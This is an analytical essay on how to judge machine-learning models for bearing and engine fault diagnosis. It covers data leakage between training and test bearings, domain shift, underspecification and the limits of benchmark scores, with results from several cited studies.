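Models with similar average accuracy can differ in how much their errors vary from one machine to another. In a small experiment on 16 C-MAPSS engines, *Rethinking RUL Prediction* (Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou) compared a neural network with a stochastic model that represents wear as a series of hidden stages. The network had a slightly lower RMSE, 33.65 cycles against 34.48. But the standard deviation of the error from engine to engine was 19.29 cycles for the network and 9.34 for the stochastic model. A planner with many engines to schedule might reasonably accept an RMSE 0.83 cycles higher for errors that vary about half as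 much.

The four characteristics do not include the choice of label, so a model could do well on all of them and still predict the wrong quantity. However, Salinas-Camus and colleagues propose that users weight the characteristics according to their needs, which ties the evaluation more closely to a stated use.

### The argument against relying on a score alone

The case for asking more of a model than a high score has three premises and a conclusion:

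1. A score holds only for the population and labels in the test.
2. Industrial tests usually differ from the intended use in population, labels or both.
3. Models with equal scores can rely on different signals, and so may behave differently in use.
4. Therefore, a high score alone does not justify relying on a model.

Statistical theory links a test score only to further cases from the same source. In practice, scores carry some information about other populations. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe what happened when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, by imitating the original procedure. Established models performed about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. So a test on one population may be enough to choose the better of two models, even if it is a poor guide to how many failures the chosen model will miss.

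Small test sets can make even the ranking of models unreliable. Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss a 2017 contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, with data on more than 4,200 families. When researchers resampled the evaluation data, the winning model for school grades changed in more than half the draws. All the entries predicted poorly, which probably made the ranking less stable, but most bearing datasets are far smaller, with only a few dozen bearings.

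Tests on the public datasets clearly differ from industrial use, because the data come from artificial damage, accelerated wear and simulated engines. The difference is less clear when a company tests a model on last year's data from its own machines. Coston and colleagues note that nearly every prediction task involves some mismatch, because the data come from the past and the predictions concern the future. They treat the degree of mismatch as the central question. It may be small for a fleet of identical pumps on steady duty, and a good test score is then strong evidence of how well the model will work in use.

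*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to AI tests, and the puzzle supports the premise about different signals. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, one bearing model may respond to impacts at the outer-ring frequency and another to a hum peculiar to the rig used to test the damaged bearings. Their results would match on every test recording but might differ on the first pump in the plant. Reynolds adds that more test cases collected in the same way may not separate the two models. Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification.

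A model that relies on the wrong signal can still predict correctly if that signal always occurs with the right one, so relying on it creates only a risk of error. The risk is greater when the prediction's use requires more than a correct label. In *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, Li and Groth (2026) argue that a model can name the right fault class and still confuse a root cause with its symptoms. For example, if a worn pump bearing lowers the oil pressure, a model that responds only to the pressure may diagnose the bearing correctly but also blame it when a blocked filter lowers the pressure. The paper is a perspective paper without new experiments, so it does not show how often this happens.

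The conclusion follows from the premises, provided that "alone" stays in it. Companies usually have other evidence to add, but Reynolds shows that separately sound studies need not add up:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Two inferences may each have enough support for their declared use, yet the inference that chains them together may not. Suppose one study shows that a model detects 98 per cent of outer-ring faults on a rig, and another shows that crews who received alarms two weeks ahead had less downtime. Together they do not show that this model would reduce downtime, because the alarms in the second study came from a different system and nobody knows whether the model on the rig can give two weeks' notice. To join the studies, someone has to show that they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or supply evidence to bridge the differences.

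### Is validity only accuracy on the right test set?

A sceptic could accept all this and conclude that the plant just used the wrong test. A better test would use randomly chosen cases from the pumps on which the model will run, labels obtained by opening the bearings, and errors weighted by their cost. External validity would then be accuracy on the right machines, construct validity would be accuracy on the right labels, and much of consequential validity would be the right choice of score. On this view, "validity" just means careful sampling, and money spent debating it would be better spent on data.

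This objection is largely correct. If a plant can run such a test on enough pumps, it should, and a good result would be stronger evidence than any argument about how the model works. But no score can show that the test set was the right one. Someone who knows pumps and the plant's needs has to decide whether a pump with a new lubricant is still the same kind of case, or whether "faulty" should include light wear. High accuracy on the test set also doesn't guarantee that the crew will act on the alarms.

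### London's argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London raised a different challenge, to people who want explanations from medical AI. Structural engineers can explain their decisions because they know in detail what makes a bridge stand, but doctors often cannot because medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain after half a century of use. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing is a better reason for trust than an explanation, and choosing a less accurate model because people can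 understand it puts patients at risk.

One model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The prediction matched the records, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. London argues that the model was right about the risk under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. Critics often cite the case as proof that doctors must be able to see a model's reasoning, but this is a problem of construct validity, which someone could find without seeing the model's workings if they thought to ask what the labels record. The same problem could arise in maintenance if a model gives a low risk of failure to a critical pump that seldom fails because fitters service it often.

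London considers a good benchmark score insufficient, but his argument undermines the assumption that the missing evidence has to be an explanation. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which developers have demonstrated its accuracy. He wants developers to test on several datasets that reflect the variety of real conditions, and to look for where accuracy breaks down. He also calls for trials that compare the system with existing practice before it enters routine use, and for ongoing audits afterwards. In a 2025 review of both sides of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against autonomous black-box algorithms, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

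Machinery lies somewhere between London's two examples, bridge-building and psychiatry. An engineer can calculate a bearing's fault frequencies from its geometry, so diagnosing a pitted ring is closer to bridge-building. London accepts that causal knowledge this good can justify reliance. Engineers know less about diffuse wear, or several faults that affect one another, so his case for testing over theory is stronger there.

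### When nobody can run the right test

London and the sceptic about validity both depend on a test that someone can carry out, but for rare failures the test can take decades. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misses fewer than one failure in 100, it would have to catch 299 failures in a row. If each of the 40 oil pumps fails once in ten years, the plant has four failures a year and needs about 75 years. Showing that the model misses fewer than one in ten takes 29 failures in a row, or a little over seven years. A company with many plants could finish sooner by combining results from all its pumps, as long as the pumps are alike.

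Predictions are especially hard to validate for critical machines. Operators will not let a turbine's bearings fail in service to test whether a model would have predicted the failure, and a timely repair after an alarm prevents the failure that would have confirmed it. Samples can also be small, since a power station may have only two turbines of a given design, whereas medical researchers can often follow thousands of patients with the same disease.

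In such cases, it is reasonable to demand the right test set, but the plant cannot get one in time. It has to rely on weaker evidence, such as tests on similar machines or deliberately damaged parts, engineering knowledge and perhaps an account of the signals that the model uses. But the lack of a decisive test is no reason to believe an explanation, since the surgeons who removed too much tissue also had an explanation.

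### Three test cases for the definitions

Suppose a simple program looks only for peaks at the outer-ring fault frequency. On pumps not used in its development, it finds 60 of 100 outer-ring faults and almost never raises a false alarm. The plant therefore has good reason to open a bearing when the program raises an alarm. Although the method is physically sound, the absence of an alarm does not justify cancelling routine inspections, because 40 in 100 outer-ring faults would go unnoticed.

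Suppose operators switch on an extra cooling fan whenever a pump runs rough, and a model learns to detect bearing faults from the fan's hum. The hum is a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in the available data but has no stable connection with the fault. The model may stay accurate for as long as the operators keep their habit, but it would have little value because each alarm would come after somebody had noticed the problem. If an automatic controller instead starts the fan when the bearing heats up, before anyone has noticed, the alarm becomes useful and the hum is a rough indicator of the bearing's temperature. Engineers who know about the controller have a reason to expect the connection to last, and can check the wiring. Without that knowledge, they would have only the model's past accuracy, which after many years might justify relying on it in that plant but not in another.

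A third model has learned to identify each of the 32 Paderborn bearings by small differences in vibration, and to assign the label that bearing had in training. If leakage puts recordings of every bearing in both the training and test data, the model can score close to 100 per cent. That score is a fair estimate of how well the model will label more recordings of those 32 bearings in their present condition. If a healthy bearing later develops a pit, the model may still label it healthy, because its labels depend on which bearing it identifies, not on signs of damage. The score does not indicate how well the model will perform on the plant's 40 pumps, whose bearings were not in its training data.

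## Test data taken from the same machines as the training data

Neural networks trained on bearing data can behave much like the hypothetical model that identifies individual Paderborn bearings. In a study that first appeared in September 2025 and was later revised, Vieira and colleagues measured how much a model's score rises when the test recordings come from bearings that are also in the training data.

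Data leakage can also occur when a developer scales the data with averages computed from the whole dataset, or tries many models on one test set and reports the best. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls the second practice test-set erosion. One warning sign it gives is a test score that keeps rising from one version of the analysis to the next without a matching gain on independent data. These flaws are not equally serious. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) points out that computing a scale from all the samples does not give a model the same information as putting exact test examples in its training set. In bearing research, most of the concern is about how researchers divide the recordings.

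### What a model can memorise under each split

Researchers can divide repeated recordings like Paderborn's by segment, repetition, operating condition or bearing.

A segment split cuts each recording into short pieces and divides them between the training and test sets. Pieces of one recording have the same background noise, sensor mounting and rig assembly, and a model can learn any of these instead of the fault. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (Matania, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that taking a rig apart to replace the bearing often changes the rig's vibration for reasons unrelated to damage. It cites a study by researchers at SKF, a bearing manufacturer, in which a model had learned how the rig transmitted vibration to the sensor.

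Overlapping segments worsen the problem because the same measurements can appear in both the training and test sets. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports this flaw in its own work. The study cut recordings into windows of 1,024 measurements, each overlapping the next by half, and then shuffled the windows into training and test sets.

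A repetition split keeps each recording whole but puts different recordings of the same bearing, made at the same speed and load, in both the training and test sets. The model can memorise how that bearing vibrates under those conditions.

A condition split tests a model on recordings from a speed or load that is absent from training, but the recordings still come from the same damaged bearings. Matania and colleagues warn that a model may learn the exact shape of a pit, which a pit in another bearing is very unlikely to match. The neutrosophic study corrected its error by switching to a condition split, holding out one motor load of the CWRU data at a time. This removes the shared windows but leaves the same faulty bearings in both the training and test data. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) describes its own CWRU tests more carefully, as tests of changed operating conditions and not of independent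 bearings.

A bearing-wise split keeps all the recordings of a bearing in the same set. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) uses 15 Paderborn bearings: five healthy, five with outer-ring damage and five with inner-ring damage. In each of five rounds, it tests the model on one bearing of each kind, uses another of each kind for development and trains on the remaining nine. The test recordings also come from a held-out operating condition, so both the bearings and the condition are new to the model.

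The rule about shared bearings has one exception. If the training data come from a bearing while it was healthy and the test data come from the same bearing after it failed, a model that has memorized the bearing as healthy will tend to misclassify it. Vieira and colleagues therefore count this as a harder test rather than as leakage.

### A synthetic example with a known best score

Nobody knows the highest score a fair test could produce on recorded vibration data, so Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples from each. Every sample has 51 features. Three are fault features, which average 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones. The other 48 are identity features, one for each bearing. Each has a value of about 8 in samples from its bearing, whatever the bearing's condition. Every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

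On a new bearing, only the three fault features help. Call them X₁, X₂ and X₃. Since half the bearings are faulty, the most accurate rule is to answer "faulty" whenever the three values are more probable for a faulty bearing than for a healthy one. With normally distributed noise, that condition simplifies to

1.5 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃) − 3 × 1.5²/2 > 0

which holds when the average of the three features is above 0.75, halfway between the healthy and faulty averages. Averaging three features cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.577. The threshold is therefore 0.75/0.577, or about 1.30, standard deviations from each average, and the best possible accuracy is

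Φ(1.5 × √3/2) = Φ(1.299) ≈ 0.903

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than z standard deviations above its mean. No model can be expected to do better than 90.3 per cent on new bearings.

When the test samples came from the training bearings, the scores went above that limit. An identity value of 8 stands out clearly enough from the noise for a model to identify the bearing and output its label. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of all the features, could do this for many bearings at once. A decision tree limited to three successive yes-or-no questions could not, so it had to rely on the fault features as the number of training bearings grew.

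Logistic regression therefore looked better on the leaked test, but the tree was more accurate on new bearings when trained on four or more bearings. The researchers chose the strength of the identity features, so the example shows that leakage can reverse a ranking, but not how large the effect is in real vibration data.

### One trained model, several test sets

Earlier studies had found large drops in accuracy on real data. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, describe two of them. When Hendriks and colleagues split the CWRU data by motor load, neural networks were 95 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 53 per cent when they split the data by fault size, which put different faulty bearings in the training and test sets. Abburi and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 85.8 to 69.5 per cent, for a simple statistical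 classifier.

Reserving some bearings for testing leaves fewer for training, so the model in these comparisons might do worse because it learned from less varied data rather than because the earlier test leaked. Vieira and colleagues ruled out this explanation by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test set, which means any difference in score must come from the test data.

For Ottawa and Paderborn, they repeated this with 20 different splits of the bearings. They also held out parts of the training bearings' data, such as the end of each recording, for the leaked tests. The table gives the average AUROC over the fault types, in per cent, where 50 is chance. The network received the raw signal over time, its frequency spectrum or its envelope spectrum.

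| Dataset | Source of the test data | Time signal | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | New bearings | 63.2 | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| CWRU | Training bearings, new load | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| CWRU | Later part of training recordings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paderborn | New bearings | 54.3 | 61.3 | 77.0 |
| Paderborn | Training bearings, new operating condition | 86.9 | 92.3 | 87.8 |
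| Paderborn | Training bearings, new repetition | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paderborn | Later part of training recordings | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Ottawa | New bearings | 87.3 | 90.2 | 87.3 |
| Ottawa | Some training bearings, with worse damage | 90.2 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ottawa | Later part of training recordings | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

On raw Paderborn signals, the network did barely better than chance on bearings that were not in its training set, but scored 98.6 per cent on new recordings of bearings that were. Testing it under an operating condition left out of training removed only part of the inflation in its score.

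Bearing-level leakage had a much smaller effect on the Ottawa data, probably for two reasons. The researchers replaced only the severe-fault test samples with samples from training bearings, so the rest of the test set was still free of leakage. Each Ottawa bearing also appears in both healthy and faulty states, so recognising the bearing is not enough to determine a sample's label.

The CWRU experiment used only three recordings for training, one for each fault type, all with the same motor load and pit size. One network trained this way identified the faults perfectly when the same three bearings ran at other loads. On bearings with larger pits, its AUROC was 94.8 per cent for inner-race faults, 78.7 for ball faults and 53.9 for outer-race faults. The internal features to which the network gave most weight had similar values for the same bearing at any load, but inconsistent values in other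 bearings with the same inner-race or outer-race fault. This is good evidence that the network had learned to recognise particular bearings.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of a new bearing from that of a new size of damage, because every pit size in the CWRU data belongs to a different bearing. It also leaves out healthy bearings, so the 63.2 per cent measures how well the network distinguishes types of fault, not how well it detects that a fault exists. Matania and colleagues consider detection the more important task. The Paderborn and Ottawa tests do include healthy bearings.

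Vieira and colleagues also report p-values of about 0.01 or less for every increase. These values are probably too low, because the 20 divisions reuse the same few bearings. But chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 30 or 40 points that recur across datasets.

### The number of bearings in training

Models trained on fewer bearings perform worse, as critics of the earlier comparisons would expect. In a separate experiment on the Ottawa data, Vieira and colleagues trained networks on one, two, three or four bearings per fault type and tested them on the rest. They kept the total amount of training roughly constant by making more passes through smaller training sets, such as 900 passes through 24 recordings and 600 through 36. The average AUROC rose with the number of training bearings.

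The same happened on the Paderborn and CWRU data and on a fourth dataset, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST). A plant that wants a better model should therefore record more bearings before recording the same ones for longer. However, each bearing used for training is one fewer for testing. The Ottawa dataset has five bearings per fault type, so training on four leaves only one of each type for testing.

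The researchers also tuned several kinds of model and tested them on 100 bearing-wise splits per dataset. The best average AUROC was 93.1 per cent for Ottawa, 85.1 for CWRU, 80.5 for HUST and 79.6 for Paderborn. Models with these scores still raised many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90 per cent of outer-ring faults in the Paderborn data, the best model also reported an outer-ring fault in about 60 per cent of the samples that had none. The false-alarm rate for inner-ring faults was 24 per cent. On the Ottawa data, the rate was between 6 and 10 per cent for inner-race, outer-race and ball faults, and 46 per cent for cage faults.

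Vieira and colleagues plausibly attribute the better Ottawa results to that dataset's greater variety. However, *When Labels Are Scarce* notes that splitting the data by bearing does not remove the Ottawa data's links between fault type, make of bearing and load. These links may account for some of the 93.1 per cent.

### How leakage changes the choice of method

Leakage raises some scores more than others, so researchers who use leaked tests to compare methods can choose the wrong one. On new Paderborn bearings, the envelope spectrum, which engineers use to find bearing faults, was the best input by almost 16 points. The ordinary frequency spectrum came first with a condition split, and the two were practically tied with a repetition split.

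It is also unclear which type of model is best. On CWRU data split by bearing, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) using standard vibration measures scored 85.1 per cent, while the best neural network scored 74.5. The random forest also scored higher on the HUST data (80.5 to 76.9), but the neural network scored higher on Ottawa (93.1 to 85.6) and Paderborn (79.6 to 69.8).

Vieira and colleagues suspect that deep learning is popular in this field partly because leaked tests favour larger models, which can memorise more. Their synthetic example supports this, but they did not test it directly on recorded data, because there they ran the leaked tests only with a neural network. Leakage can also inflate the scores of simpler models. Matania and colleagues gave four basic statistics of each signal to a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label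 of the most similar training example. Both came close to 90 per cent accuracy on a segment split of the CWRU data. When the researchers kept all recordings of each fault shape together, both did worse than always guessing the most common label.

### How common leaked tests are

To see whether the problem persists, Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers published in 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not specify its method. None described a split by bearing. Seventeen reported results above 97 per cent, including five that reported 100 per cent.

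The sample is too small and selective to estimate a rate for the whole field. The team searched one journal, *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, and randomly drew ten of the matching papers that trained and tested models on a single dataset. It then added eight papers from other journals and did not describe choosing them at random. The audit shows that these papers used splits that can leak, but not how much each score was inflated. Someone would have to repeat the work with separate bearings for training and testing to find that out.

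Vieira and colleagues cite earlier work which found that 40 of 41 studies using the CWRU data had designs open to this bias. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, reviewed 55 studies that used the Paderborn data and concluded that only six dealt with the problem properly. Of the other 49, they identified ten as likely to be affected. In their own experiments, on Paderborn data and a set from McMaster University, accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent depending on how the data were split.

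The popularity of the CWRU data set is part of the problem, because it has only two healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor. A study that puts healthy recordings in both the training and test sets must either use the same bearing in both or train on one bearing and test on the other. Vieira and colleagues train on one and test on the other. Rosa and colleagues avoid the choice by using all the healthy recordings for testing, which they can do because they treat each fault type as a separate yes-or-no question.

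### High scores on separate bearings

Some studies report excellent results without any apparent leakage. Lessmeier and colleagues reported 98.3 per cent accuracy on their Paderborn data with separate training and test bearings, and at least two later studies reported strong results on strict splits of the same data. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, although they say that all three studies describe their splits clearly.

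The original results may still be right even though the reproduction failed. The methods may depend on details that Vieira and colleagues did not match, or they may be better. The choice of test bearings could also matter. In the tuned experiments on Paderborn data, the AUROC of the best network had a standard deviation of 13 points across splits, so a study that used only a few splits could have happened to use an easy one. If the high scores hold up, they would show that models can learn to diagnose new Paderborn bearings, but leaked tests would be no more informative, because good and bad models alike score high on them.

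Independent evidence mostly supports the lower scores. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, tested eight types of model on fixed splits. They used macro-F1, an average across classes that falls with both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 1.000 on CWRU data when only the motor load and speed changed, but 0.512 when the test faults were of a different size. On four Paderborn bearings absent from training, the best score was 0.355, though this was a very small test, with only one bearing for each class.

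"Leakage-safe" in their title means that no recording appears in both the training and test data. The perfect CWRU score comes from a test that used the same faulty bearings for training and testing, which counts as leakage by the standard of Vieira and colleagues.

Sharing bearings between the training and test sets does not guarantee a high score, however. In another test by Knap and colleagues, the two Paderborn sets contained the same bearings, but the test recordings were made at a lower speed, and the best average score was only 0.537. A large enough change in speed may make a memorised bearing hard to recognise, which could also explain why Vieira and colleagues' condition-split results varied so much between divisions.

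### Leakage in run-to-failure data

In remaining-life prediction, the recordings form a sequence, and neighbouring recordings have almost the same label. A model trained on an engine's recordings from cycles 100 and 102 can estimate the remaining life at cycle 101 without having learned much about wear.

Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues examined this problem in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (July 2026), using a neural network that both diagnoses a machine's condition and predicts its remaining life. Their data came from one of the University of Cincinnati's run-to-failure bearing tests, summarised as 3,999 successive rows of vibration statistics. The network received windows of 30 rows. When each window started one row after the last, neighbouring windows shared 29 rows, and diagnostic accuracy was 99.9 per cent with the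 windows split randomly between training and testing. The researchers then cut the run into 44 separate blocks and assigned whole blocks to training or testing, so that no row appeared in both. Accuracy fell to 30.0 per cent, with results from 20 to 60 per cent depending on the random seed.

The 99.9 per cent is clearly unreliable, but the difference between the two figures is a poor measure of leakage. The researchers based the "diagnosis" only on position in the run, labelling the first 55 per cent as one class, the next 25 per cent as another and the rest as a third. A program that always chose the first class would be right about 55 per cent of the time, so a network with 30 per cent accuracy had failed to learn the task. In the final version of the experiment, which did no better, the network's accuracy on validation data collapsed within five passes through the training data. The rule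 for stopping training did not detect this because it used only the error in remaining life.

The block split also left only 368 windows for training, whereas the same share of the overlapping windows would have been almost 2,800. Vieira and colleagues avoided this weakness by keeping the trained model fixed.

The block split also does not test the network on a new bearing, because all 44 blocks come from the same run. The study's C-MAPSS results have a similar problem. On the first C-MAPSS subset, Shamim and colleagues report 84.1 per cent accuracy in classifying engines into four stages of wear. They cut the data into blocks of about 150 cycles and assigned the blocks at random to training and test sets. The 100 engines lasted 206 cycles on average, so many must have contributed data to both sets. Splitting the data by engine would better estimate the network's accuracy on new engines.

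### Component-wise splits in a plant

Many plants cannot split their data directly by bearing because they organise it by sensor and don't record which bearing was installed when. Vieira and colleagues suggest that these plants test on sensors that contributed no training data. A sensor can also pick up vibration from the bearing next to it, so they prefer to keep nearby sensors on the same side of the split or to hold out whole machines. If the model is meant for machines it has never monitored, holding out whole machines is the right test, though it also introduces domain shift.

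Engineers can look for signs of leakage in a model that someone else has tested. *Model validation in machine learning* suggests checking whether a model can identify the source from the features, and whether the score drops sharply when each source's data are kept entirely in either the training set or the test set. If a model can tell which of the 40 oil pumps produced a recording, a fault detector trained on the same features could memorise each pump's label. This does not prove that the detector has done so, but it is a good reason to repeat the test with different pumps for training and testing.

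Even a strict component-wise split can fail to reveal a shortcut that all the components share. Vieira and colleagues give the example of interference that appears in every faulty recording but in no healthy one.

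## New machines and changed operating conditions

A bearing-wise split tests a model on bearings it wasn't trained on, but usually in the same rig, with the same sensor and over the same range of speeds and loads. A plant's pumps may differ in all these respects, so a model that scores well on a leak-free test can still fail on them. Engineers call such a difference between training and use "domain shift".

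### Changes in the readings, the prevalence and the signs of a fault

*Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas, 2021) defines a shift over time as a change in the joint probability P(x, y), where x is the sensor readings and y is the quantity to predict. The same definition works for a difference between two machines.

Readings can move into a range that the training data did not cover. The distribution of readings, P(x), then changes, even if the right answer for any given reading stays the same. Martinez and colleagues use models that predict a wind turbine's normal power output from air temperature, wind speed and turbulence, and they treat a departure from the prediction as a sign of a possible fault. A model trained only on winter data has little basis for predicting output in July, so they recommend training on a whole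 year of data.

Faults can also become rarer or more common, which changes P(y). In the Paderborn data, 26 of the 32 bearings are damaged. Suppose a model gives a recording a 90 per cent probability of damage, and this is well calibrated for the Paderborn mix. In a plant where one bearing in 100 is damaged, an identical recording would mean a probability of only about 2 per cent. An engineer who knows roughly how common faults are can correct for this without retraining:

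new odds = old odds × (odds of a fault in the plant ÷ odds of a fault in the training data)

Here that is 9 × (1/99) ÷ (26/6), or odds of about 0.021.

Changes in P(x | y), the distribution of readings that a given fault produces, are the hardest to correct. A pit in the outer ring of a 6203 bearing causes about 76 impacts a second at 1,500 revolutions per minute but 61 at 1,200. A model that relies on a peak at 76 Hz will miss the pit in a slower pump. Dividing every frequency by the shaft speed corrects this error, but it doesn't correct for the different resonances that a new speed may excite, or for a sensor in a new position, which picks up the same impacts through different parts of the machine.

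### Seven tests with a whole group left out

Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, compared random cross-validation with a stricter test on seven tasks from six public datasets. Random cross-validation randomly divides the samples into parts and tests on each in turn. In the stricter test, they left out a whole group of samples at a time, such as all samples recorded at one motor load.

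| Task | Group left out | Result with the group left out |
|---|---|---|
| CWRU bearings, type of fault | One of four motor loads | Near-perfect for some models |
| Paderborn bearings, healthy or faulty | One of four operating conditions | Classical methods a close second |
| Hydraulic rig, state of the accumulator | One of three levels of cooling | Classical methods best, at 85% |
| Hydraulic rig, state of the valve | One of three levels of cooling | Classical methods best, at 97% |
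| Electromechanical axis, five stages of wear | One of four devices | All models close to guessing |
| Carbon-fibre plate, damaged or intact | One of four damage positions | Classical methods best |
| Gas sensor, concentration of naphthalene | One of three ethanol levels | Classical methods a close second |

The gas-sensor task has nothing to do with machine faults. The researchers included it because its signals resemble those in condition monitoring.

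The study tested four types of neural network: a multi-layer perceptron, a convolutional network, a residual network and WaveNet, which Google developed to generate audio. The classical methods compute features from the signal, select the most useful ones and pass them to a simple classifier. The researchers tried 70 combinations of these steps.

All the models were nearly perfect on five of the seven tasks with random cross-validation, but when a group was left out, only a few came close to that, on the CWRU and valve tasks. The largest drop was on the electromechanical axis, where guessing among five equally common stages would score 20 per cent. The choice of method also mattered much more when a group was left out, with the best and worst classical combinations about 60 percentage points apart on the hydraulic tasks.

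Goodarzi and colleagues report that classical methods outperformed the networks on four tasks. They name three of these, the two hydraulic tasks and the carbon-fibre plate, and say that classical methods lost narrowly on CWRU, Paderborn and the gas sensor. The fourth must therefore be the axis, where no method worked well. The team also limited each training run to 60 seconds, which put the networks at a disadvantage. The study is good evidence that a network is not automatically the better choice for a small industrial dataset, but weaker evidence that classical methods transfer better in general.

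Some of the results are probably still too high. The CWRU and Paderborn tests split the data by operating condition and use the same bearings in training and testing, a practice that inflated scores in Vieira and colleagues' experiments. Only the axis task tests the model on a different device, and it had the worst result. The researchers point out that these datasets were not designed to study domain shift, so the size of each shift is unclear.

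### Equal test scores, different models

Models that rely on different signals may perform equally well on test data, a problem called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that, because of this problem, even models with the same design and training data can behave differently under new conditions.

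One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days for which a person is infectious. Case counts from this stage can be used to estimate only the difference between β and 1/D, not the two values separately. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But the standard equations predict that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second. An engineer who fits a wear model only to a bearing's early months, when it shows little wear, may have the same problem.

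D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training examples. The classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions of those images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

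Their closest parallel to a change of sensor comes from medicine. Ten models for detecting eye disease, again identical apart from the random seed, varied more on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of the models were calibrated similarly on the four camera types used in training, but clearly differently on the new one.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a model that predicted the quality of sheet-metal parts from production speed, when it should have used the forces applied to the metal. If speed was the better predictor in the training data, every retrained model should have the same defect. This would be a structural conflict, in which the highest test score requires the wrong signal. The problem is different if speed and force predicted quality equally well. Different random seeds might then produce models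 that rely on different signals, and collecting data at more speeds could distinguish between the two signals.

There is some evidence that more varied data help. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests under realistic data shifts, provides training data from several sources and a separate shifted set for choosing between models. Excluding two datasets that measure performance on small subgroups, the average standard deviation was slightly higher under shift (2.6 points) than without it (2.0 points).

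A plant can check for underspecification before it has any labelled faults by training a model several times and comparing the predictions on its own recordings. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of classifiers disagreed on 24.5 per cent of ordinary test images, but on 50.9 per cent of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Frequent disagreement is a reason not to trust any one of the models, but agreement is less informative because the models may all rely on the same shortcut.

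### Transfer to another test rig

In *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined ten public bearing datasets to build one model for many machines. The model takes vibration signals and a description of the bearing's geometry, speed and load. When they split the samples at random between training and testing, it identified the type of fault with 99.4 per cent accuracy. When they left out each dataset in turn, training on the other nine and testing on the one left out, accuracy ranged from 20 to 63 per cent and was below 50 per cent for nine of the ten datasets.

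The model did better at telling healthy bearings from faulty ones, with 63 to 91 per cent accuracy on the left-out datasets and an average of 73 per cent over all ten. A program that always answered "faulty" might do almost as well, because about 71 per cent of the samples in the mixed test set were faulty. Zou and colleagues may therefore be too generous in taking the result as a sign that the model learned some general features of a healthy machine. The comparison is rough because the share of faulty samples probably differs between datasets.

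Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng (2026), in *FreqCondNorm*, found a similar drop with a different model. The model was 99.2 per cent accurate on CWRU recordings after training on others from the same dataset, but 24.7 per cent accurate when they left CWRU out of training. It was 82.1 per cent accurate on MFPT, a small bearing dataset it had not been trained on, but only 9.9 per cent accurate on a gearbox dataset. Fitting a simple classifier to the model's internal features with gearbox labels raised the gearbox accuracy only to 12.1 per cent, so the features contained little useful information about gearbox faults.

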